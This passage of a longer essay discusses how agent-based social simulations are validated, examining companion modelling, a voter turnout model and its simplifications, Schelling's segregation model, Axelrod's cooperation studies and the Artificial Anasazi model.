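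Edmonds and Moss say that the real proportions of households inclined to copy neighbours or heed the company are unknown. These proportions are free parameters in the model, but they are what a water company would most want to know, since the savings from an appeal depend on how many people listen to it and how many others copy them. The model supports the claim that mutual influence *could* produce a collective response to drought, but it can't predict how much water an appeal would save.

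Measuring the proportions would be difficult. Manouseli's paper on household water demand finds limited evidence on what affects consumption, both in normal conditions and in droughts. KWR, a Dutch water research institute, explored agent-based models of water demand and concluded that they are not simple to build and that none was ready for use. The original model is also hard to recheck because, according to the catalogue entry for Edmonds and Moss's article, no model code was found.

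Moss writes that detailed data acquired after the modelling confirmed the pattern of unpredictable bursts of volatility that the water model had generated. This evidence is more independent because the modellers couldn't have tuned the model to data they didn't yet have. But the data confirmed only the general pattern, not the timing or size of any particular burst, or what proportion of households listen to whom.

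### Companion modelling

Moss places this work in a tradition called companion modelling, which a group of French researchers including François Bousquet and Olivier Barreteau developed in the 1990s. Stakeholders, the people whose situation the model represents, help design and refine it, sometimes by playing a role-playing game based on it. Moss contrasts this with a study of haggling over perishable food in Seoul, which included interviews with 40 grocery stores and 30 shoppers. He counts the interviews as involvement rather than participation, because the stores and shoppers had no part in designing the model or judging the results.

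A companion model represents social processes as the participants perceive them. Most modellers instead assume that some real process generates the data and that a model should capture it. Moss calls this process "something of a mystical concept", since no one can observe it directly.

On that view, the judges can help to build the model without making it worse. If farmers and officials want to set out how each side sees a dispute over water, they are the right people to say whether the model is accurate. But a model can describe everyone's view accurately and still be wrong about what will happen in the next drought. Moss is right that companion modelling avoids many of the economists' problems with validation, partly because describing people's views is easier than predicting events. Someone who uses the same model to choose a policy still needs to predict what that policy will do.

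### A model of why people vote

Edward Fieldhouse, Laurence Lessard-Phillips and Edmonds applied KIDS on a larger scale in a model of voter turnout. They began with 54 "causal stories" about why people vote, each describing a single chain of cause and effect, and designed the program so that it could represent most of them.

The voting model has about 1,200 agents, who live in households and take their starting characteristics from a British survey of 1992. They are born, go to school, find jobs and partners, move house and die. They also talk about politics, and an agent who hears enough of this talk becomes more interested and starts more conversations. Agents who feel a duty to vote can pass that feeling on when they talk to others. Agents normally vote if they have this sense of duty or are in the habit of voting. They acquire the habit by voting in three elections running and lose it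 by missing two. Illness or a new baby can keep them at home, and agents who are going to vote may bring their partners along.

*A Complex Model of Voter Turnout*, the modellers' own page for the program in the Computational Model Library, describes the model as explanatory, meant to show that certain complicated explanations of turnout are plausible. The modellers stress that they did not tune its many parameters to fit turnout data, and that these "are set (or could be set)" from evidence. But a parameter that someone could measure, but hasn't, is still a guess. The most important parameter is the influence rate, which scales how often people start political conversations and largely controls turnout. The documentation lists it among the scaling parameters, not among the main ones that data could in principle settle. According to the release notes, the most important bug fixed in the second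 version scaled the effect of this parameter.

The model's results differ from those of simpler models. Loughran, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Disruptive Norms*, report that an earlier study with the model found no large cascades, in which persuading a few people to vote leads many others to vote. In their own experiments, adding immigrants at a rate of 1 per cent a year raised turnout among non-immigrants by one or two percentage points for most of a hundred-year run, and by four or five at the end. They write that KIDS makes them confident that they have captured the complexity of network influences on turnout. That seems too strong, because each causal story has evidence behind it but the stories leave out how they interact, and those interactions produce results like this one.

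Loughran and colleagues attribute the effect to the way immigrants change discussion networks. They may be right, but the program has so many connected parts that it is hard to tell, which is Axelrod's objection to detailed models.

### Taking the voting model apart

*Staged Models for Interdisciplinary Research* (Lafuerza, Dyson and colleagues, 2016) was written by Edmonds and a group of theoretical physicists. They accepted that the voting model was too complicated to understand completely and studied it as if it were a natural phenomenon by observing and measuring it, building simpler models of it and comparing the results.

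The first reduced model had no social network, so anyone could talk to anyone. It had no political parties, so no one stayed at home because voting had never got them the result they wanted. It had no children, and new agents appeared at the age of 18. A single probability that depended on age replaced illness, new babies and other obstacles to voting. The population size was fixed.

What survived was the division between two kinds of outcome. With a high influence rate, about 80 per cent of people voted in both models, and with a low one, about 20 per cent did, although the full model's figure was somewhat higher. In both, interest leads to conversation and conversation to interest, which keeps turnout high once it is high and low once it is low. The researchers took the reduced model's parameters from the full one and did not tune them to make the outputs agree. They discovered the two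 regimes only by studying the reduced model, because it ran over 1,000 times faster and they could try many more settings. (Some of that speed probably came from the programming language, since they wrote the reduced model in C and the full one is in NetLogo, a slower language made for agent-based models.)

The models disagreed at intermediate influence rates. The reduced model was bistable there, so the same starting conditions could lead to either high or low turnout by chance, while the full model gave intermediate turnout. Someone who had started with the reduced model might have concluded that chance can decide whether a town has high or low turnout, which doesn't happen in the full model under its usual settings.

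Lafuerza and colleagues suspected that the missing network caused the bistability. They divided the simple model's agents into household-like groups of one to eight, whose members all knew each other, and then redirected 12 per cent of the links to people in other groups. The bistability disappeared, and turnout began to rise at about the same influence rate as in the full model. When they gave the full model's agents many more links than usual, that model could become bistable. This is good evidence that they had found the right cause, because they had used the simple model to predict a behaviour that nobody had built into the full one.

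With the network in place, the simple model's turnout was a little too low when the influence rate was high. Letting some of the long-distance links change every year raised turnout, sometimes too much. Having immigrants arrive as households rather than individuals lowered it, because newcomers with little interest in politics then talked mostly to each other. With both changes, the simple model matched the full one well at every influence rate tested. The researchers chose these additions after seeing where the models disagreed, which usually makes a good fit less impressive, but here they could check the full model and confirm that it contained changing friendships and immigrant households.

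The simpler model also exposed an assumption in the rules for conversations, which let people make each other more interested in politics but never less. Lafuerza and colleagues found that turnout is higher when immigrants settle among the existing population as individuals. They note that this finding depends on the one-way influence, for which they cite some evidence. The same rule may help explain why immigration raised turnout in the experiments of Loughran and colleagues, since conversations with newcomers could only increase people's interest.

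### From a simulation to an equation

In *Simplification and analysis of a model of social interaction in voting* (2015), Lafuerza, Dyson and colleagues simplified the model again until they could analyse it mathematically. Each person has an interest score, which rises by one with each conversation they receive and gradually falls back to its natural level. People who score below 6 start no conversations. Those who score 6 to 8 start an average of 0.322 at each opportunity, and those who score 9 or more start an average of at least 0.794.

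Let *λ* be the average interest that people have gained from conversations, *γ* the rate at which it fades, and *K* the influence rate. Let *g*(*λ*) be the average number of conversations that people start per opportunity when the gained interest is *λ*. In a steady state, conversations replace interest as fast as it fades:

*γλ* = *K g*(*λ*)

On a graph, the left side is a straight line. The right side is S-shaped, because hardly anyone talks when interest is low, many people start talking as the scores pass 6 and 9, and after that talk can increase only a little. A straight line can cross an S-shaped curve once or three times. When there are three crossings, the lowest represents a quiet town and the highest a talkative one, and both states last. The middle crossing is a tipping point between them. The equation gives three crossings for *K* between 2.8 and 10.4. In simulations, both outcomes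 occurred only for *K* between about 4 and 9, perhaps because random events push a town out of the weaker state.

The equation also explains the effect of the network. In small, separate groups, some people hear far more political talk than others, so they don't all pass the thresholds together. This flattens the steep part of the curve, leaving one crossing instead of three. Greater variation in people's natural levels of interest has the same effect. Since real populations are varied, Lafuerza and colleagues suggest that this kind of bistability may not be widespread in reality.

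### Whether layers make a detailed model understandable

These models are an example of the layering that Edmonds recommends, with the equation at the bottom and the model built from evidence at the top. Lafuerza and colleagues point out that a computer can't, in general, simplify the program automatically and make the experiments unnecessary, because Alan Turing's work implies that no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. Machine learning can produce an approximate copy of a simulation, but the copy is often as opaque as the original.

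The chain counters the claim that nobody can understand a detailed model, because people now know why turnout in this one has a high and a low regime and why the change between them is gradual. But this understanding covers only one output over one range of settings. The reduced models have no parties, so a researcher who wanted to study who wins would have to build another reduction. The work is also slow, as the researchers admit.

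The lower layers also add no evidence about real voters, so researchers still have to check the full model against real voters. No British general election has had a turnout close to 20 per cent, so the low-turnout regime may describe places that don't exist, at least at general elections. To know which regime a real town is in, researchers would have to measure how often people there talk each other into voting.

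A defender of KISS could also argue that starting with the simplest model, where the chain ended, would have saved years of work. Lafuerza and colleagues observe that this model resembles the threshold models of collective behaviour that sociologists have used since the 1970s, in which people join in once enough others have. But a modeller who started there would have found the two regimes and the bistability without a detailed model to show that the bistability disappears once people live in households.

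## What a simple model can and cannot show

The one-equation model of voting would predict turnout in any real town poorly, but it shows very clearly how political talk can keep itself going. Whether it is a good model depends on what it is used for. Edmonds and other modellers distinguish seven purposes, each with its own standard of success. Their central claim is that a modeller who has justified a model for one purpose must justify it again before using it for another.

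### The seven purposes

A predictive model must reliably anticipate data that the modeller does not yet know, with useful accuracy. It does not have to resemble its target. For example, people could use the gas laws, which relate the volume, pressure and temperature of a gas, long before anyone knew why they hold. Two common mistakes are counting a good fit to known data as a prediction and relying on a model without knowing the conditions under which it predicts well.

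An explanation needs plausible mechanisms that produce the observed outcome step by step. Stephen Lansing and James Kremer built a simulation to explain how farmers in Bali share water through agreements that their temples enforce. The simulation let them compare the temple system with alternatives, but it doesn't predict that farmers elsewhere will set up such temples. Such an explanation is weak if the simulation matches the data only because of very special parameter values or an assumption hidden in the code. Other mechanisms may also match the data.

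A description records what is important about one observed case, or a few. After long discussions with people at a British water company, Moss described in 1998 how they handled crises at a pumping station. A description succeeds if readers can trace its parts to evidence. But modellers tend to record whatever is easy to program, and readers may assume that other cases are similar.

In theoretical exploration, the modeller studies a set of mechanisms for its own sake, mapping how it behaves under many settings and trying to refute each conclusion with further runs. Much of the work on the voting equation was of this kind. A bug is disastrous here because the modeller then describes mechanisms that nobody intended, whereas a bug in a predictive model may not matter as long as the predictions keep coming true. The modeller can also try too few settings, or mistake the results for findings about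 the world.

A model used as an illustration only has to make an idea clear. The model of a ten-household street does this for the spread of a fashion, and one run that shows the effect clearly is enough. But people may draw broader conclusions from it, even though a small change to the rules might make the effect disappear.

People use a model as an analogy when they think about one thing in terms of another, as Axelrod did with fish and divorces. A good analogy gives them new ideas, but it is useless as evidence, because they can make the model fit almost anything by choosing each time what its parts stand for.

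When the purpose is social learning, people build a model together to understand each other, as in companion modelling. In Nan Province in northern Thailand, researchers did this with cattle herders and foresters in conflict over land. Some of those involved at first refused to meet the herders, but the villagers and the forest agencies later designed a joint experiment on artificial pastures. That counts as a success whether or not the model was accurate. The process fails if the most powerful participants impose their view, and it can leave everyone with too much faith in the model.

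The same program can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. A shop could perhaps have used the model of neighbours copying each other to decide how many shower heads to stock, even though the model's explanation of why people bought them was wrong. A group of farmers in the Cévennes, in southern France, played a role-playing game about pine trees spreading into their pastures, and then asked to use the model behind the game to plan what to do. The modellers designed a new version with a finer map.

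Some evidence about a model carries over from one purpose to another. Modellers don't need to repeat a check for bugs in the same code, and repeated correct predictions are a reason to look for the model's mechanism in the target. But a model fails in different ways for different purposes, and a test designed for one purpose may not detect failures that matter for another.

### Schelling's checkerboard

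Schelling's ultimate concern in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) was the separation of black and white Americans. A small invented version of the model shows why such sharp segregation need not come from strong prejudice.

Twelve households live in a ring, six of kind X and six of kind O. Each looks at the two houses on either side and is content if at least two of those four neighbours are of its own kind. If the two kinds alternate all the way round, everybody is content:

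X O X O X O X O X O X O

Now suppose that the households at numbers 6 and 7 exchange houses, for reasons that have nothing to do with their neighbours:

X O X O X X O O X O X O

The households at numbers 4, 6, 7 and 9 now have only one neighbour each of their own kind. Let discontented households of different kinds exchange houses if they wish. Number 4 exchanges with number 9:

X O X X X X O O O O X O

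All four are now content, but the exchange has left numbers 2 and 11 with one neighbour each of their own kind. They exchange too:

X X X X X X O O O O O O

Everyone is content again, and the ring has split in half. If numbers 6 and 7 had changed back, the alternation would have returned. But only three kinds of pattern satisfy everyone: strict alternation, blocks of three, and blocks of six. A household alone between two of the other kind is content only if the next house along on each side is its own kind. Its neighbours are then alone too, and so on around the ring, which gives strict alternation. Pairs also fail. So unless the households restore the alternation exactly, they can settle only in blocks, even though none of them asked for blocks.

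Schelling moved counters by hand, with somewhat different rules. In one trial, he placed 70 counters in a line and treated each as content if at least half of its eight nearest neighbours were of its own kind. At the start, 26 were not content. After two rounds of moves all were content, 81.5 per cent of neighbours were alike, and 30 counters had no neighbour of the other kind. On a board of 208 squares, about a third of them empty, the share of like neighbours rose from about half to between 80 and 90 per cent, depending on the order of the moves.

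The strength of the demand for like neighbours matters more than some retellings of Schelling's model suggest. Edmonds and the other modellers say that a wish for 30 per cent could be enough to produce segregation. With equal numbers of each kind, Schelling found only slight segregation when counters demanded about a third, with fewer than three like neighbours for every two unlike ones. When they demanded half, there were more than four like neighbours for every unlike one. But where one kind outnumbered the other two to one, a demand for about 35 per cent left the minority with twice as many like neighbours as unlike ones, compared with half as many in a random arrangement.

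Schelling's model refutes the claim that sharp segregation *requires* strong prejudice. A single exception is enough to disprove a claim about what is required, and the exception can be imaginary as long as it follows from its assumptions. The result mainly shows that nobody can deduce what residents want from a segregated map. In another trial, each counter stood for a resident who wanted three neighbours of the same kind and did not mind how many were of the other kind. Just over 75 per cent of neighbours ended up alike, so a wish for company produced much the same map as a wish not to be outnumbered.

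For the same reason, the model is no evidence that mild preferences segregated Chicago. If strong prejudice and mild preference can both divide a city, we cannot infer from the division which of them caused it. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and wrote that individual choice might rank only third, behind them. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebooks, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation as Americans practised it.

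Finding out what happened in Chicago requires studying the city and the people who bought, sold and let its houses. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, quotes Morton Grodzins, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, who reported in the 1950s that real estate operators talked freely about "tipping" a building or a neighbourhood. Sometimes they could do it by selling a single house to a black family, after which white residents would start to leave. Schelling's model does not include such sellers.

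Arnold (2014), in *What's wrong with social simulations?*, approves of Schelling's model because its main assumption is testable. Researchers can find out whether people leave when the share of unlike neighbours passes some limit. Arnold cites research suggesting that people respond more to the mix they expect in future than to the present one, and concludes that the assumption is false. This damages the model as an explanation but does not affect the refutation, which never depended on real people following the rule.

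A policymaker would need the model's rule for how residents behave to be roughly right. The Civil Rights Act of 1968 made it a federal crime to refuse to sell or rent a home to someone because of race, and Hegselmann writes that Schelling's models made clear that a ban might not be enough. Arnold agrees that this use of the models doesn't depend on what caused segregation in the past, because a government also has to think about what could sustain it in future. But a government that acts on this warning is relying on the rule, so it would need evidence that Schelling did not need for his illustration.

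### Axelrod's tournament

Axelrod invited people to submit programs to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Tit for tat won, and then won a second tournament. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he concluded that successful strategies begin by cooperating, retaliate when the other player refuses to cooperate, cooperate again afterwards, and do not try to outscore the other player.

How well tit for tat scores depends heavily on who else enters. Suppose that two players get 3 points each in a round if both cooperate and 1 each if both refuse, and that a player who refuses while the other cooperates gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Over 200 rounds, two players using tit for tat score 600 each. Against someone who always refuses, tit for tat loses by 199 to 204. If every player meets every other once, a single tit-for-tat player among nine who always refuse comes last, with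 1,791 points to their 1,804 each. With two tit-for-tat players and eight who always refuse, the two tie for first, with 2,192 points each to the others' 1,808.

Arnold reports that each of Axelrod's conclusions fails in some version of the game. The folk theorem, a general result in game theory, implies that the repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, so there is little reason to single out the one with tit for tat.

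Axelrod wanted to explain the unofficial truces that soldiers on opposite sides of the Western Front often arranged in the First World War, although their commanders tried hard to stop them. He argued that the two sides were playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and much of the history fits. Soldiers answered a breach with limited retaliation, and they showed how well they could shoot by hitting a harmless target such as a barn. The truces collapsed when headquarters began to order raids, which the soldiers could not fake effectively.

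*Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) compares this account with its main source, a history by Tony Ashworth. Retaliation was usually about three times as strong as the breach, which isn't tit for tat. Breaches were also common, though there would have been none if both sides had played tit for tat from the start. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. The game doesn't explain why they were absent the rest of the time, whereas Ashworth explains it largely by the different attitudes and incentives of elite and ordinary units.

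The raids are Axelrod's best evidence, because they changed the conditions for cooperation and what followed was the change the theory would lead us to expect. But many soldiers expected the same change without any theory. Northcott and Alexandrova seem right to conclude that the game does not explain the truces. Edmonds and the other modellers classify the game as an analogy.

It is harder to say whether the game is a useful analogy. Northcott and Alexandrova doubt even that, since the soldiers already understood reciprocity and the game draws attention away from the rituals and moral feelings that kept truces going. This is a little harsh, because someone who has never read Ashworth could learn from the game to ask whether two enemies expect to meet again, which is a sensible question to ask about other conflicts.

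The sticklebacks are a fairer test, because biologists turned the analogy into a hypothesis. When a predator approaches, one or two fish may leave the shoal to inspect it, and Manfred Milinski's 1987 experiments seemed to show that they used tit for tat. According to Arnold, researchers abandoned this idea after a long controversy. In 1997 Milinski and a co-author treated it as an open question whether the fish were cooperating at all. The analogy was useful because it led to an experiment, but the hypothesis was probably wrong.

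### How *The Limits to Growth* became a forecast

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), written for the Club of Rome, Donella Meadows and colleagues presented a computer model of the world. The model tracked totals such as population, industry and natural resources, with no individual agents, and illustrated how delays in their effects on each other could lead to a catastrophic fall in population.

Suppose a town grows by ten people a year and its well can supply 100. If the town council relies on a head count that is three years old, the town will have 130 people by the time the council learns that it has reached 100. The town would also outgrow its well if it grew by five or twenty people a year, though by fewer or more people. This may not happen if the price of water rises as the well runs low, because people would then notice the shortage without waiting for the head count. Economists made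 this objection to *The Limits to Growth*, whose model included neither prices nor innovation.

Meadows and colleagues wrote that their graphs were "indications of the system's behavioural tendencies only", not exact predictions. Many readers still took them for forecasts, and critics later mocked how those forecasts turned out.

The book often describes the variables in its model as if they were the real things, so a sentence about falling population could refer to a number in a program or to people dying. It says the model was built to investigate five actual trends, including malnutrition and the depletion of resources. It also calls the model developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers, but doesn't explain how they could use it. A minister who is told that a graph of the future is useful but is not a forecast has to guess how to use it.

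Some defenders now say the model forecast rather well. Edmonds and the other modellers answer that it did so only for some variables, over a short period with no major turning point in the data. That is a serious limitation, because the collapse is a turning point, and many models of steady growth would also have matched the years before it.

### What can be said for very simple models

Schelling's model is a proof of possibility, which shows that one thing can occur without another. Arnold points out in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities* that such a proof establishes only what can follow from the modeller's assumptions, not what can happen in reality. But people often misjudge what follows from a set of assumptions, and a tiny model is a very good way to expose these mistakes. Anyone can repeat the moves on the ring of twelve households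 with a pencil, which nobody could do with the full voting model.

The value of such a proof depends on whether anybody believed the opposite. Axelrod's tournament showed that cooperation can do well among self-interested players with no authority to enforce it. This surprised many people, though game theorists already knew from the folk theorem that such cooperation was possible. After so many variations on the tournament, another one surprises almost nobody. Arnold accepts that a thought experiment doesn't need full validation, but argues that few simulations deserve this exemption. He cites a survey of 279 articles on agent-based models from 1998 to 2008, in which 35 per cent of the models had both their mechanisms and their results checked against the real system.

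The social psychologist James Sakoda devised an early checkerboard model in the 1940s and later published a model similar to Schelling's but more general, in the same journal and one issue earlier. It received much less attention than Schelling's, and Hegselmann finds two citations of it in the next ten years. Schelling's fame and the technical demands of Sakoda's model explain much of the difference, but Hegselmann also notes that Schelling addressed an urgent political question, while Sakoda's title would have reminded many readers of parlour games.

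Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, lists 16 reasons for modelling other than prediction. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using a model, Epstein argues, but one whose assumptions are hidden and untested. Writing the model down lets other people check what follows from it. Researchers can also use a model to work out what to look for, as when physicists searched for radio waves because Maxwell's equations implied that they existed. And a model can explain something without predicting it, as plate tectonics explains earthquakes even though nobody can use it to say when the next one will come.

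All this is true, but writing an assumption in code doesn't make it more likely to be true. Most social simulations haven't passed the kind of severe tests that Epstein's examples from physics had. His point about explicit models is a good reason to build one and let others criticise it, but not a reason to believe the results.

Epstein's better examples are simple models that are "fruitfully wrong", such as the classic equations for epidemics. In their simplest form, these equations describe a population that mixes evenly. If each infected person would infect three others when no one is immune, then once more than two-thirds of people are immune, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average and the outbreak shrinks. Real people don't mix evenly, so the true threshold may not be two-thirds. The existence of a threshold depends much less on such details, and it is what students need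 to learn.

Some philosophers argue that a minimal model can explain a real pattern by showing which details do not matter. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, for instance, discuss a model in which particles hop about on a grid. It looks nothing like a real liquid, but it reproduces the way many liquids flow. Liquids made of very different molecules obey the same equations of flow, so the molecular details can't explain the pattern they share.

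This works for liquids because physicists have measured many of them and have a theory of why the molecular details drop out. A social simulator needs equivalent evidence that the omitted details make no difference in the target system. Northcott and Alexandrova likewise allow that an idealised model can explain when its falsity does not matter for the purpose at hand. Arnold, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, requires a simulation to include all the causally relevant factors. This may sound stricter, but it is nearly the same condition, because a factor that makes no difference isn't causally relevant. Defenders and critics of simple models could agree on this standard and still disagree about how often anyone has met it.

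One way to look for such evidence is to vary the model. Schelling's result holds on boards of many shapes, and the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Aki Lehtinen have argued that such robustness can support conclusions about the real world. Arnold considers this a potentially dangerous leap, because a real city differs from every board tried so far. Varying the model also can't reveal the effect of something that every version leaves out, and neither can the agreement between simple models that Levins valued.

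Where the evidence is missing, a simple model may still provide what Grüne-Yanoff, in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, calls a potential explanation. For Schelling's model to explain segregation in Chicago, someone would have to show that people there moved because of the mix of their neighbours, and that discrimination and differences in income had little effect on where they lived. Schelling gave a reason to expect that income did matter, since separation by income might first make people conscious of colour, and their preferences might then keep them apart even after incomes had evened out.

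## Why a good fit does not prove the mechanism

Modellers often lack direct evidence of people's reasons, which Schelling's model would need, and rely on fit instead. When their model's output looks like the data, they infer that its mechanism produced the data.

If one model reproduces a pattern that its rivals can't, that is a reason to prefer it. But by Bayes' rule, data multiply the odds between two mechanisms by the ratio of the probabilities that the mechanisms give to those data. If both make the data equally probable, the ratio is one, and even a close fit leaves the odds unchanged. A modeller who has tried only one mechanism has only one of the two probabilities and can't calculate the ratio.

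### Two rules and one curve

In an invented town of several thousand households, surveyors count once a year how many households have a water-saving shower head. In five successive years, they find that 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent do. Over time, these figures form an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off.

One modeller explains the curve by imitation. Each household without a shower head visits a randomly chosen household about 1.1 times a year, and buys a shower head if that household has one. If *F* is the share of owners, it grows at the rate

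d*F*/d*t* = 1.1 *F*(1 − *F*)

Early on, few visits lead to a purchase because few households own the product. Later, nearly every visit does, but few households are left to buy. Under this rule the ratio of owners to non-owners triples every year, from 1:9 to 1:3, 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1, which matches all five surveys.

Another modeller explains the curve by falling prices and unequal incomes, with no household influencing another. A household buys a shower head once the price has fallen to a thousandth of its yearly income. The price starts at £81 and falls by a third each year, to £54, £36, £24 and £16. In this town, 10 per cent of households earn more than £81,000, 25 per cent more than £54,000, half more than £36,000, 75 per cent more than £24,000 and 90 per cent more than £16,000. This model therefore also matches all five surveys. If the price falls smoothly and incomes are suitably spread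 between these points, the two models agree on every day of the five years, so extra surveys of the total wouldn't distinguish them.

Now suppose the manufacturer has been advertising all along and stops when ownership reaches 50 per cent. In the imitation model, advertisements prompt half of the visits, so the number of visits halves, and ownership reaches 63 per cent after one year and 75 per cent after two. In the price model, people were only waiting for the price to fall, so ownership still reaches 75 and then 90 per cent. The effect of advertising is an extra assumption in each model, and the surveys can't test it because the advertising never stopped while they were going on. A manufacturer who believed the price model would cancel the advertising to save money, and would lose sales if households were really imitating each other.

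### The Artificial Anasazi

Archaeologists can't experiment on a society that no longer exists, so they rely heavily on how well a simulation fits the evidence. Long House Valley in northeastern Arizona covers 96 square kilometres. The Kayenta Anasazi, ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples, farmed maize there until about 1300, when everyone left. *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) compared a simulated history of the valley with the archaeological one.

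The modelers built the landscape from estimates of how much maize each hectare could have produced each year, based on tree rings, pollen and sediments. The agents are households of five people, and each person needs 160 kilograms of maize a year. A household that expects to run short moves to the nearest free plot that should feed it, or leaves the valley if there is none. When a daughter grows up, she can start a new household.

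In an earlier version of the model, the population rose and fell roughly as it should have but was far too large. When the modellers adjusted the households to reduce it, the population collapsed too early. They then let households differ in how long they lasted, when they stopped having children and how readily they split, which added six free parameters. Two more set the average harvest and how much it varied. The modellers searched for the values of all eight that best matched the archaeological household counts. The resulting population followed those counts closely, although it was too low for the first 200 years and somewhat too high at its peak just after 1100.

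Axtell and colleagues explicitly define explaining a history as specifying agents that "grow" it. They conclude that, by this criterion, their environmental account "goes a long way toward explaining this history".

Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, re-implemented the model and compared it with a much simpler calculation of the valley's carrying capacity. This is the number of households the land could feed in a given year, found by counting the plots that yield enough for one household, without simulating any decisions. Janssen found that the model's success depends on two parameters that adjust the carrying capacity. Simulating the households' behaviour improves the fit only modestly over assuming that the valley was always at carrying capacity.

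The two parameters are the harvest multiplier and the variability of the harvest, and simple arithmetic shows why the multiplier has such a strong effect. In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, a plot's yield is a base figure for its zone and that year's weather, multiplied by a soil-quality factor and the harvest multiplier. In the northern and middle valley, the base figure for an ordinary year is 821 kilograms, and a household needs 800. With the multiplier at 1, a plot of average soil is just enough. At 0.56, Janssen's best-fitting value, the soil has to be 1.74 times as good as average in an ordinary year, 1.24 times in the wettest years and 2.3 times in the driest. Only unusually good plots can then feed a household, and their number changes sharply with the weather. When Janssen fitted the carrying capacity alone, the best multiplier was 0.56 by one measure of fit and 0.54 by another,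 so including households in the model hardly changed the best value.

Axtell and colleagues called differences between households crucial to the model's accuracy. But in the original settings with the best average fit, every household had the same chance of splitting. That chance stayed at its old value, while the average harvest fell by 40 per cent.

The match is still decent evidence that the supply of maize limited how many people lived in the valley. Two fitted numbers can set the size of the population and how strongly it responds to the harvest, but the dates of the good and bad years come from the environmental record, which the modellers did not tune to the population. The match is weak evidence about how people chose their fields, because a model in which nobody chooses anything fits the population nearly as well.

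The conclusion about the abandonment is shakier. In the simulation, a smaller population could have stayed in the valley after 1300. Axtell and colleagues infer that social factors pushed or pulled the remaining people away, and that the number who could have stayed is a clue to how strong those factors were. They also mention disease, and the possibility that too few people were left to keep their institutions going. But that number also reflects everything the model leaves out, plus any error in a harvest multiplier that the modellers chose to make the simulated population match the historical estimates.

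If the households' behaviour adds so little to the fit, other behaviour should fit just as well. Gunaratne and Garibay (2020) tested this in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, using a program that evolved new rules for choosing a plot. The program combined nine factors, such as soil quality and the presence of neighbours, and favoured the rules that brought the simulated household counts closest to the archaeological ones. In 15 of 20 searches, the winning rule had a lower error score than the best earlier calibration of the nearest-plot rule, which scored 733.6.

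The winning rules had little in common. Under one, households took the plot with the best soil (a score of 706), and under another, the plot with the highest yield the year before (714). Under one, they preferred to settle near households with similar stocks of maize (710), and under another, they avoided such neighbours (701). Moving to a different zone of the valley was the winning rule in four separate searches, with scores from 715 to 753. This 38-point range is more than half the spread between the best and worst of all 20 winners, so luck could explain much of the difference between rules.

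Gunaratne and Garibay also compared three new rules with the nearest-plot rule, running each new rule 100 times, and all three fit the household counts significantly better. This is a fair reason to doubt that households simply took the nearest plot. They also conclude that the households probably chose good soil and wanted company. Archaeological evidence that villages in the region had a common political organisation is a better reason than the fit to believe they wanted company, because it doesn't come from the same household counts.

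### Compulsory generosity

A modeller can also be wrong about which mechanism is at work inside the program. In 2001, Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Axelrod published a model in which agents help others like themselves, although nobody returns a favour. Each agent has a tolerance and a visible tag, which is a number between 0 and 1. An agent gives to another if their tags differ by no more than the giver's tolerance. A gift lowers the giver's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Agents with higher scores leave more offspring, which usually inherit their parent's tag and tolerance. High levels of giving evolved, apparently because agents could recognise their own kind.

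Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, wrote two independent versions of the program and aligned them with the original. This gave them enough confidence in their copies to examine how the model worked. The result depended on the rule that an agent gives when the difference between its tag and another agent's is "no more than" its tolerance. Because tolerance can't fall below zero, agents with identical tags always have to give to each other.

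This would hardly matter if the tags were random, because two random numbers would practically never be the same. But an offspring keeps its parent's exact tag nine times out of ten, so the population soon fills with copies that have to give to each other. If the rule is "less than" instead, an agent with zero tolerance gives to nobody but still receives gifts from the copies that do give. It therefore leaves more offspring than they do, and the giving dies out.

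The program worked as described, so an ordinary check for bugs would not have revealed the mistake, which was in the explanation. The giving depended on agents being forced to give to their copies, not on agents choosing to help those who resembled them.

The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected that similarity would not lead to cooperation if agents with identical tags could refuse to help each other. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, accepted that such agents had no choice in their model, but disputed the conclusion. The model may still suit organisms that automatically benefit their copies, such as cells that leak a useful chemical to whatever is next to them, but people can usually refuse to help.

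### Punishing those who don't punish

In another of Axelrod's models, from 1986, 20 agents get regular chances to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Any agent that sees the cheating may punish the cheat, who then loses 9 points, but the punisher also loses 2. Each agent's boldness determines how readily it cheats, and its vengefulness determines how readily it punishes. Agents that score well leave more offspring. Because punishers lose points, vengefulness tends to die out and cheating becomes widespread.

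Axelrod then added a metanorm, which let agents punish anyone who had seen cheating and not punished it, with the same payoff losses as for punishing a cheat. The norm against cheating held in all five runs of 100 generations. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) ran Axelrod's model 1,000 times for a million generations each. After 100 generations the norm against cheating was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found. Later it usually collapsed, whatever the starting conditions. When almost nobody is bold enough to cheat, there is almost nobody to punish, so vengeful agents score about the same as forgiving ones. Vengefulness can then drift downwards by chance. If it is low when somebody cheats, cheats and forgiving agents do better than the few who punish,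 and the norm collapses.

This explanation led Galan and Izquierdo to the strange prediction that a greater temptation to cheat would help the norm survive. Further runs confirmed it. When they raised the gain from cheating from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost every run, because the greater temptation keeps a little cheating going and agents that fail to punish it keep getting caught.

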